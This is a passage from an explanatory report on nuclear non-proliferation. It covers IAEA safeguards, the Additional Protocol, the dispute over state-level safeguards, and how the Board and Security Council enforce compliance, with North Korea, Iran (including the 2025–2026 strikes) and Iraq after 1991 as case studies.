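North Korea was much less welcoming. When its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single campaign. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside equipment at its reprocessing plant, and the particles they collected pointed to several campaigns. American satellite images also showed two disguised structures nearby that looked like stores for radioactive waste. Any waste inside would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military sites.

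In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused, the Board demanded one, and North Korea threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then reported the case to the UN Security Council, which could not get inspectors into the suspect buildings either. The agency had caught a probable lie using the old agreement, but its strongest inspection power had not gained it access. It did not demand another special inspection of any country over the next three decades.

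South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991, gave inspectors far more access than the agreement required. They could visit and take samples at any place they thought necessary. They asked about a nuclear test shaft under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert and about an abandoned laboratory outside the fence of a nuclear site. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. It then let the agency interview former managers and workers. The inspectors learned a great deal about checking whether a declaration is complete, but mainly because the government had decided to disclose its weapons program.

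After these cases, the agency changed what it could under the existing agreements. From 1992 it asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. In 1995 the Board accepted that inspectors could take environmental samples wherever they already had access. The agency's lawyers then separated the proposals that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new consent from states. A committee open to all member states began negotiating the new powers in July 1996, and the Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

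### What the Additional Protocol added

The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that a state may sign or refuse. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about its whole nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, its plans for the next ten years and every building on a nuclear site. It must also declare factories that make specialised equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment. It must declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the research involves no nuclear material.

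Inspectors also get broader access. They can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they are already there inspecting. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot give them access to a location must try to meet their request at a neighbouring one or in some other way. On these visits the inspectors look around, measure radiation and take wipe samples.

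These powers are limited. The agency must make its request in writing and give the reason. If it has a question about a declaration, it must normally let the state reply before making a request. It is not allowed to check every declaration routinely, and it needs a further decision by the Board to sample the air or water across a whole region.

The state can also insist on "managed access", under which it controls how inspectors see a sensitive place. It might cover a control panel, turn off a computer screen or lead the inspectors along a fixed route. It may do this for safety, to protect commercial secrets or to stop knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons from spreading. But it must still let the inspectors do enough to rule out undeclared nuclear work.

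In the United States, the government must give the owner or occupant written notice before inspectors visit a company's site. If the owner refuses entry, officials can ask a court for a warrant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subsidiary arrangements*, a company can also have the government negotiate with the IAEA on procedures for managed access to its site.

The negotiators left out several powers that more ambitious inspectors would have wanted. The agency's staff had suggested checking certain imports, but this was among the proposals dropped before the formal talks (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, vol. 2, 2010). The final lists cover equipment specially designed for nuclear use but not dual-use goods, such as machine tools that car makers also buy.

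Research raised constitutional questions, because democratic governments cannot simply order private laboratories to hand over their plans. The Protocol therefore requires less information about private research than about work that the government funds or authorises. It excludes theoretical and basic science, so a physicist who publishes a paper on neutrons has nothing to declare. This exclusion is acceptable because inspectors can still look for nuclear material.

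The five nuclear-weapon states each chose how much of the Protocol to accept. The United States accepted all its measures but kept the right to exclude places for national security reasons. Russia and China accepted only measures that could reveal something about their dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the other states would not have approved the Protocol without some commitment from the five.

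By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Japanese Mission in Vienna (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states and India have Protocols to more limited agreements, which brings the total to 146.

Accepting a Protocol does not guarantee a good verdict. The best verdict, called the "broader conclusion", covers hidden as well as declared material. In its report for 2025, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states, the same number as the year before, and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements (EU 2026). Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion, because the agency could not verify some of its material for reasons outside the Ukrainian government's control.

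### The dispute over judging whole states

The Additional Protocol gave the agency new powers through a negotiated text. A later change, the "state-level concept", raised the possibility that the agency's permanent staff, its secretariat, would gain influence without such a text. Under the old system, plants of the same type got the same number of visits whichever country they were in. The secretariat now plans its checks around a country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole.

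The secretariat had practical reasons for wanting this. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), in the five years to 2014 the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14% and the agency took on 136 more plants and other locations. New plants were also becoming harder to inspect. The secretariat argued that working mechanically through a checklist wasted effort that inspectors could devote to sensitive material. Treating all reactors alike also made little sense after Iraq, since a country with an enrichment industry has more ways to cheat than one that has a single reactor and buys its fuel abroad.

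The idea dated from the early 1990s, but many governments felt that nobody had properly explained it to them. In September 2012 the General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, asked for a report. The 2013 report raised so many questions that the agency's head promised a second. The secretariat held six technical meetings with member states before issuing the second report in August 2014.

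Russia led the opposition. Its representative, Grigory Berdennikov, argued in a speech that October that fixed criteria for each type of plant had left little room for politics, whereas a judgement about a whole country could become a way to punish opponents and reward friends (Arms Control Law, *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). The secretariat would consider, among other things, how well a state cooperated and what the agency's experience there had been, and Berdennikov pointed out that both depend on the secretariat's own opinion. Russia also thought the phrase "related technical capabilities" was so vague that it could cover almost anything.

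Berdennikov also worried that hostile governments might feed the agency false accusations, or use its inspectors to check what their own spies had told them. The Russian government wanted the secretariat to reveal the origin of any information it had not collected itself, and to defend that information in an open debate in the Board.

The danger is real, since the governments with the most information about a suspected programme are often the suspect's enemies. But intelligence services would probably give the agency much less if it had to reveal where every tip came from. North Korea's case suggests that comparing outside information with evidence inspectors collect themselves is a better protection. The American images were persuasive partly because the agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's account. Berdennikov's argument was about who would judge the evidence and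 by what rules. He did not dispute that the agency could look for undeclared work, even in states without an Additional Protocol.

In the 2014 document, the secretariat promised that the state-level concept would give neither the agency nor states any new rights or duties. It also promised not to indirectly impose the requirements of an Additional Protocol on a state that had refused one, and to keep politics out of its assessments. It said analysts studying a country's possible routes to a bomb would focus on nuclear material, not weapon design.

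In September 2014 the General Conference added, by consensus, the condition that a state must agree to the practical arrangements for checks on its territory. Berdennikov called this "a serious improvement". But Russia did not get the rule it wanted on outside information, or a closed list of the factors the secretariat could consider.

The secretariat has since tried to make the judgements depend less on who makes them. In 2019 it began to standardise its method, and experts from thirteen countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a model secret plant with standard times for processing a bomb's worth of material. Analysts now sort each route by how long a state would need to complete it: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. By mid-2025 the IAEA had revised its plans for 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the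 method for the others, including states without an Additional Protocol, which Russia had particularly wanted to protect.

Russia still objects to state-level safeguards. In May 2026 Mikhail Kondratenkov, one of its delegates, told an NPT review conference that they remained "merely an experiment" until the Board had received a full report and made a decision. He also insisted that the Additional Protocol must stay voluntary, according to the text published by Russia's mission to the United Nations, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*. A month later, the EU told the Board that it supported the state-level concept.

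The opposition therefore slowed the secretariat and extracted promises from it, but did not stop it. The secretariat still makes some of the judgements that Russia complained about. Outsiders have trouble telling how fairly it makes them, because the confidentiality rule that protects states also hides the details of its assessments of them.

### More access, but the same subject

Since 1971 the agency has learned much more about nuclear programmes, and its inspectors can visit many more places. They still look for nuclear material and the means of making it. The agency's mandate has not expanded to cover missiles, chemical weapons or how governments treat their citizens.

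Safeguards have hardly spread even to other bomb materials. Neptunium, a metal that forms in reactor fuel, could in principle be used to make a nuclear weapon. In 1999 the Board could have tried to bring it under full safeguards, but settled for asking states to report on it voluntarily. Under the standard agreement, when the Board adds a material to the safeguards list, the change applies to a state only once that state accepts it.

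The need for consent limits the agency in practice, as the "small quantities protocol" shows. This protocol excuses states with very little nuclear material from most inspections. The Board decided in 2005 that the original version was too lax, but it could not rewrite agreements that states had already signed. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version. The agency kept asking them to change it and, when they did not, stopped drawing conclusions about them.

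Brazil is a harder test, because it enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It has never accepted an Additional Protocol, and nobody has imposed sanctions on it for that. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its new Resende plant to protect the design. After months of argument, the agency accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the uranium and the surrounding pipes without a full view of the machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did put some pressure on Brazil in 2011, when it made an Additional Protocol a normal condition for buying enrichment technology, but it worded the rule so that Brazil and Argentina could rely on their joint inspectorate instead.

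The Board has restrained the agency in a different way. The secretariat needs the Board's support for any new legal power, and the Board's 35 member governments include rivals who suspect one another's motives. The agency also depends on member states for money, and they held its regular budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, even as its work grew. When the secretariat revised its state-level method, it had to do so within its existing resources. An inspectorate that cannot raise its own revenue has difficulty expanding without permission, although a tight budget can also prevent useful inspections.

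None of these checks covers everything the agency does. Xinhua reports that the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. It needs no state's permission to look at them. Its analysts also read scientific papers, company websites and trade records. The agency can expand this monitoring at little cost, and states control it mainly through their say over how the agency may use the results.

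Consent also means less for a government already under suspicion. Brazil could refuse the Additional Protocol and carry on as before. Iran signed one in 2003 while trying to keep its case out of the Security Council. It stopped applying the Protocol in 2006, after the Board sent the case there anyway. Later that year the Council imposed sanctions on Iran and, in the same resolution, called on it to ratify the Protocol.

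## How violations are reported and punished, with Iran as the example

The agency has no police, court or army. Its inspectors can discover a violation and its Board can announce one, but only governments can punish the state responsible. Under this system of state-mediated enforcement, governments also police their own people. Iran's case shows that such a system can do great harm, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite it.

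### From the inspectors' report to the Board's vote

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, sets out the procedure. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides it into five steps. (Pierre Goldschmidt used to run the agency's safeguards department.)

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, the agency's head.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
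3. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right at once.
5. The Board reports the case to all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

A simple majority of the governors voting is enough, and no country has a veto. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear aid and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These are the agency's only penalties, and they would have little effect on a government that had built a secret programme with black-market parts. The Board has tended not to use them because it feared the state would leave.

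In practice, governments make choices at almost every step of the process, although the Statute makes it sound automatic. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that no case had followed the path the Statute's drafters imagined. The Director General often tries to settle a problem quietly before telling the Board. The Board may then ask for more inspections, or wait months before it reports a country.

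Member states have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board may report a state without proof of cheating if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". John Carlson (2022), in *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"*, defends this rule, arguing that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb. He thinks the Board still needs enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not. Even so, the rule pressures a suspected government to show its innocence.

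The Board has also treated similar offences differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in laboratory experiments without telling the agency. A few months later the Director General reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. The Board made no formal finding against either country and reported neither to the Security Council. Goldschmidt considers both cases non-compliance and thinks that politics partly explains the decision on South Korea. The Board had reasons to be lenient with South Korea, which had come forward itself and whose experiments were small. But Iran was able to cite these inconsistencies in its defence.

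Agreement on the Board has become harder to reach. In 1991, 31 of the 35 governors voted to find Iraq in non-compliance. Only 22 voted against Iran in 2005, and 17 against Syria in 2011. Findlay attributes the decline largely to a split between Western governments and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, but also to increasingly technical and ambiguous evidence.

### What the Security Council can do

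A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states. The countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons therefore decide whether to punish violations by the others, and any one of them can veto action against a friendly country.

The Council can ignore a case, demand cooperation, order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise force. Member governments, not the Council, carry out the sanctions by writing them into national law, freezing accounts in their banks and searching cargo in their ports. A committee of Council members monitors how well they do this.

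The Board has reported six states, two of them twice.

| State | Year reported | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret weapons programme | The Council had already ordered disarmament; years of sanctions, then a US-led invasion in 2003 |
| Romania | 1992 | Secret plutonium work under the former communist government | No penalty |
| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | Incomplete declaration and refusal of inspection; later, expulsion of the inspectors | No UN sanctions until it tested a bomb in 2006 |
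| Libya | 2004 | Secret weapons programme, which it had agreed to give up | No UN penalty; the US eased its sanctions |
| Iran | 2006 and 2026 | Undeclared nuclear work and poor cooperation | UN sanctions from 2006, lifted in 2016 and restored in 2025; attacks in 2025 and 2026 |
| Syria | 2011 | Probable secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | No Council action |

Punishment depended little on how serious the offence was. Libya had bought parts for a bomb programme, but the Board praised its cooperation and reported it "for information purposes only". In 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. Syria cooperated far less and still escaped UN sanctions, because Russia and China opposed any action.

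### North Korea and the price of weak enforcement

According to Findlay, the gap that first alarmed inspectors in North Korea was about 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy. The agency pursued it anyway, and in April 1993 the Board reported the case to the Security Council. By then North Korea had given notice that it would leave the NPT. The Council asked it to reconsider but did not impose sanctions, which China opposed. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

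In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site, but Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a war might have killed a great many people. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang to calm the crisis. In October the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants, with inspectors watching, in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

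The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already given the rest in 1993. The Board reported the case to the Council again in February, and the Council again imposed no penalty.

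The UN first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and thirteen years after the first report. By 2017 North Korea had carried out six tests, and the Council had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. The bans badly hurt the economy, but North Korea kept its weapons, and outside researchers now estimate that it has about fifty warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

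A stronger enforcer might have stopped North Korea in 1994, or it might have started the feared war. Weak enforcement spared Koreans that risk, but it also allowed North Korea to build a nuclear arsenal after promising not to.

### A law against private traffickers

North Korea had exploited the weak penalties for states. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had exploited a different gap. The NPT places no duties on private businessmen, and many countries had no law against what the network's suppliers were doing.

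The Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to forbid private groups and individuals to make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to punish anyone who helps or finances them. States must also guard and account for the relevant materials, police their borders and license exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties bind even India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the NPT.

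The Council normally uses these powers against a particular country or conflict. This time it made a general law for all states without asking them to ratify it. Governments including India and Pakistan were uneasy about fifteen countries legislating for all the others. Supporters answered that a treaty would take years, and that terrorists or smugglers might act before it was ready. To reassure the doubters, the Council stated that nothing in the resolution would change any state's rights under the NPT or the agency's responsibilities.

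Resolution 1540 has no penalty for a state that neglects its duties. A committee collects reports from governments and matches those that need help with others that can provide it. Many poorer countries have been slow to pass the laws the resolution requires. National courts try the smugglers, which makes the arrangement much weaker than the international punishment of individuals that Baruch suggested in 1946. It also means that the protection of a suspect's rights depends on those courts.

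The resolution is the regime's clearest departure from the rule of consent because, unlike the Additional Protocol, it legally binds a state that has not agreed to it.

### Iran: how a hidden plant led to sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent inspectors, and by November 2003 it had established that Iran had been working on centrifuges for eighteen years and had hidden much of its nuclear activity.

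Governments disagreed about what to call Iran's conduct. According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016), the US government pressed the agency to use the word "non-compliance", hoping this would send the case straight to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that yet. The agency's lawyers told Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, that he could choose his words. He reported instead that Iran had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply". Iran had meanwhile agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, so the Board did not yet refer the case to the Security Council.

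In August 2005 Iran resumed turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September and reported it to the Council the following February. Iran has long argued that the referral was illegal because the inspectors had never used the required word, "non-compliance". Goldschmidt calls this a distinction without a difference, and is surely right that a breach of a duty to comply is non-compliance. But the argument over the word, and more than two years of delay, show how much governments controlled a process that the Statute describes as a series of duties.

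In July 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The NPT does not forbid enrichment, so the order gave Iran a duty that other members did not have. Iran kept enriching, and the Council imposed sanctions that December and added to them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all of them. The sanctions first covered nuclear and missile goods and later banned the sale of heavy weapons to Iran. Governments also had to freeze the assets of listed companies, officials and scientists. Punishment extended the regime's power beyond what the NPT bans. In 2010 the Council forbade Iran to work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, although missiles are outside the IAEA's mandate.

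The United States and the European Union did even more economic damage by acting on their own. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Medicine was exempt, but many banks were afraid to handle the payments, and patients went without some imported drugs. Ordinary Iranians had no practical way to challenge the sanctions, but some companies did. Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, won a case in Britain's Supreme Court in 2013 because the British government could not justify singling it out.

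### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of it and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. In return the other governments would lift most of their nuclear sanctions.

The monitoring went well beyond a normal safeguards agreement. Instruments measured enrichment levels continuously, and inspectors could visit Natanz every day. They also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts and tracked uranium starting at the ore mills, a stage the standard agreement exempts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could order it to let inspectors in. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an order, and the dispute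 could last no longer than 24 days.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto. Any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them off. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but none could veto the return of the sanctions. Baruch had wanted punishment without a veto for every state. The idea became law only for Iran, for ten years and with Iran's agreement.

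By December 2015 the agency had finished its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009, though it complained that Iran had not answered all its questions. UN sanctions ended in January 2016. Iran kept to the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 anyway. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about missiles. He restored American sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms left Iran. No inspector or international body had found a violation that justified these steps. Iran waited a year and then began to break the limits one after another. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring, and that April it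 began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

A second dispute was developing over sites that Iran had never declared. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The agency followed up some of the leads and found particles of processed uranium at several sites. Russia's delegate had worried in 2014 about this situation, where a hostile government's spies point the inspectors at a target. But the agency had its own samples, and Iran never credibly explained them. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that the sites belonged to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s.

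### A vote and two wars

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records the two grounds: Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites, and the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. The Board did not report the case to the Security Council, a step that needed a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

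Israel began bombing Iran the next day. It hit nuclear plants and military targets and killed at least fourteen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites. Iranian officials counted more than a thousand dead in the twelve-day war. The agency pulled out its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

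In late August, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's procedure to bring back UN sanctions. Russia and China tried to delay this but lost the vote, and the sanctions came back into force at the end of September. Iran had agreed in Cairo that month on how inspections could restart, but it cancelled the arrangement in November after the Board passed another resolution demanding information.

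The United States and Iran held talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, present as a technical adviser. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Strikes hit the entrance buildings at Natanz and badly damaged a heavy-water plant. One strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

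In June the Board demanded access but did not involve the Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September, while the war was still going on, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. That week, US forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

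The referral has changed little. The Council discussed it on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls it largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. Both countries also deny that the old sanctions are back in force. Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that their refusal to recognise the committee overseeing those sanctions has effectively blocked its work. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that eight Western and Arab governments had called on every UN member in June to apply the sanctions, but for now each government decides for itself.

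In November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. Before the bombing began in June 2025, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, but they have not been able to check any of it since. They have also never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the plant was. By 13 November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

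Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It has also said that safe access to the bombed plants is materially impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that Grossi saw no technical obstacle. Murphy (2026) adds in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable, but physical damage cannot explain the whole refusal. The June 2025 bombing left thirteen of Iran's declared facilities untouched. Of these, Bushehr's three units are the only ones inspectors are known to have visited since the second war began.

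### Did the regime cause the bombing?

There is a good case that the force used against Iran came from outside the non-proliferation regime. Neither the Board nor the Security Council authorised the attacks, and the United States and Israel justified the 2025 strikes as self-defence. On the first day of the bombing, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and recalled resolutions in which the agency's members had declared such attacks unlawful. The agency also lost most of its knowledge of Iran's uranium because of the attacks.

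Earlier cases also suggest that the Board's findings do not determine whether a country is attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without any finding by the Board. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. But the Board's findings against North Korea and Libya led to no attack on their nuclear sites. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations for the 2025 operation in November 2024, seven months before the vote.

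Iran's government sees the agency as part of the attack. *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026), a commentary from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, accuses Western powers of using nuclear oversight to pressure Iran. The source is partisan, but some of the facts support it. The United States helped propose the June 2025 resolution and bombed Iran ten days after the vote. In 2026 it helped refer Iran to the Council for, among other things, keeping inspectors away from places the United States had bombed. When Netanyahu announced the first war, he said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, a figure based on the inspectors' measurements. A few days later, with the war already under way, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

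The attackers could therefore cite the findings in public to justify the attack, though the findings were probably not their motive. Even that does serious harm, because it gives a suspected government a reason to fear honest inspection. But the Board gave the attackers no legal authority that they could use against the next country. No other state had to join them, and Russia and China openly opposed them.

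Sanctions are different because the UN measures of 2006 to 2010 followed from a report by the Board and a vote of the Council, so responsibility for them lies with the regime rather than with a few governments acting alone. They are the better example of a coercive prohibition working as designed. They put pressure on Iran's government for years, harmed people who had no say in its nuclear policy, and ended when the government accepted a deal.

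Other governments can also compare what happened to the states that broke the rules. North Korea left the NPT, built a bomb and has not faced an attack on its nuclear sites. Libya gave up its programme, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was still an NPT member and had inspectors in the country. Some Iranian politicians have concluded that membership does not protect Iran and have called for withdrawal, though its safeguards agreement was still in force in 2026.

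## Iraq, 1991 to 2010: inspection, sanctions and war

Iraq is the strongest evidence against the claim that the nuclear ban stayed mild. After 1991 foreign inspectors could search any building in the country, and a UN embargo shut down most of its trade. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, citing banned weapons that turned out not to exist, and then governed Iraq.

### The programme next door to the inspectors

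Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), by Leslie Thorne, who led one of the later searches, reports that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were separating plutonium, converting uranium and testing ways to enrich it, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

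Their main method used calutrons, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends the beam with a huge magnet. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than the rest, so it lands in a separate pocket. Iraq built a calutron plant at Tarmiya, which it passed off as a transformer factory, and was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. It supplied the programme with more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, which it had produced itself and had no duty to report.

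After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to make one bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that the agency was inspecting. The Gulf War stopped the work, and Iraq did not admit to the plan until 1995.

### A defeated country's terms

On 3 April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and all material it could use in a nuclear weapon. It also had to give up any laboratory or factory that supported such work. Iraq accepted three days later.

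These terms went well beyond the NPT, which lets its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under safeguards. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), Iraq became the only country forbidden to possess either separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In August the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991) required Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

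The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which formed a small Action Team. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the other weapons and helped the IAEA. Iraq agreed to give the inspectors rights that had little in common with the ordinary rules, in an exchange of letters that the United Nations (1991) published in its legal yearbook.

| | Standard safeguards agreement | Iraq after 1991 |
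|---|---|---|
| Places | Agreed points at declared plants | Any site, above or below ground, without notice |
| Choice of inspectors | The state can refuse a person | Free entry for anyone the UN sent |
| Documents | The minimum the agency needs | Any relevant record, to copy or take away |
| Interviews | No general right | A right to conduct them |
| Aircraft | None | Photography from the air and, under Resolution 707, flights anywhere in Iraq |
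| Cost | Mostly the agency's | Iraq's |

From 1996 the monitoring also covered trade, and every country had to notify the UN when it sold Iraq goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Inspectors could then follow the goods to the factory and tag them. UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission* describes a plan to assume that any such import Iraq had not declared was for weapons. The Stockholm peace institute SIPRI called UNSCOM "the most intrusive verification regime ever devised".

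Iraq consented to inspections only as a defeated government accepting ceasefire terms. But the inspectors' powers applied only to Iraq, and the Security Council had tied them to a list of weapons. Inspectors could search anywhere in the country for a missile, but they had no authority over its schools, courts or newspapers.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

The first inspection team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991 and found that bombing had wrecked it. Iraqi workers had stripped out the equipment and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what the buildings had been for. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for a transformer factory. Veterans of the American wartime programme that enriched uranium with calutrons studied the inspectors' photographs.

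In June a second team went to find the magnets. Soldiers kept the inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. The team arrived at the next camp unannounced. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying calutron parts. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but within days Iraq declared its enrichment work.

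That September another team, acting on intelligence, searched two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents on the design of a bomb. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors take the documents out of the car park, so the inspectors stayed there for several days while television crews filmed the stand-off. They left with a report on work towards an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear core.

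The agency then dismantled the programme. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest by the Federation of American Scientists, demolition teams blew up more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor. The agency destroyed or disabled some 1,900 pieces of equipment, and by February 1994 it had shipped all known weapon-usable material out of Iraq. A summary by UNSCOM (1998) lists as destroyed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and a biological weapons factory.

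By 1998 the agency had found no sign that Iraq had ever built a nuclear weapon or made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. It also found no sign that Iraq could still produce a useful amount. The inspections had worked very well as disarmament, although nobody could be certain of that at the time.

The uncertainty was largely Iraq's own doing. In March 1992 it admitted that it had left many weapons out of its first declarations, but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It had kept 85 operational missiles while declaring 48, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In a briefing, UNSCOM (1998) called this secret destruction its biggest problem, because inspectors had to confirm the destruction of weapons they had never seen. Iraqi officials also coached witnesses and, according to the Arms Control Association, denied for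 four years that Iraq had ever had a biological weapons programme.

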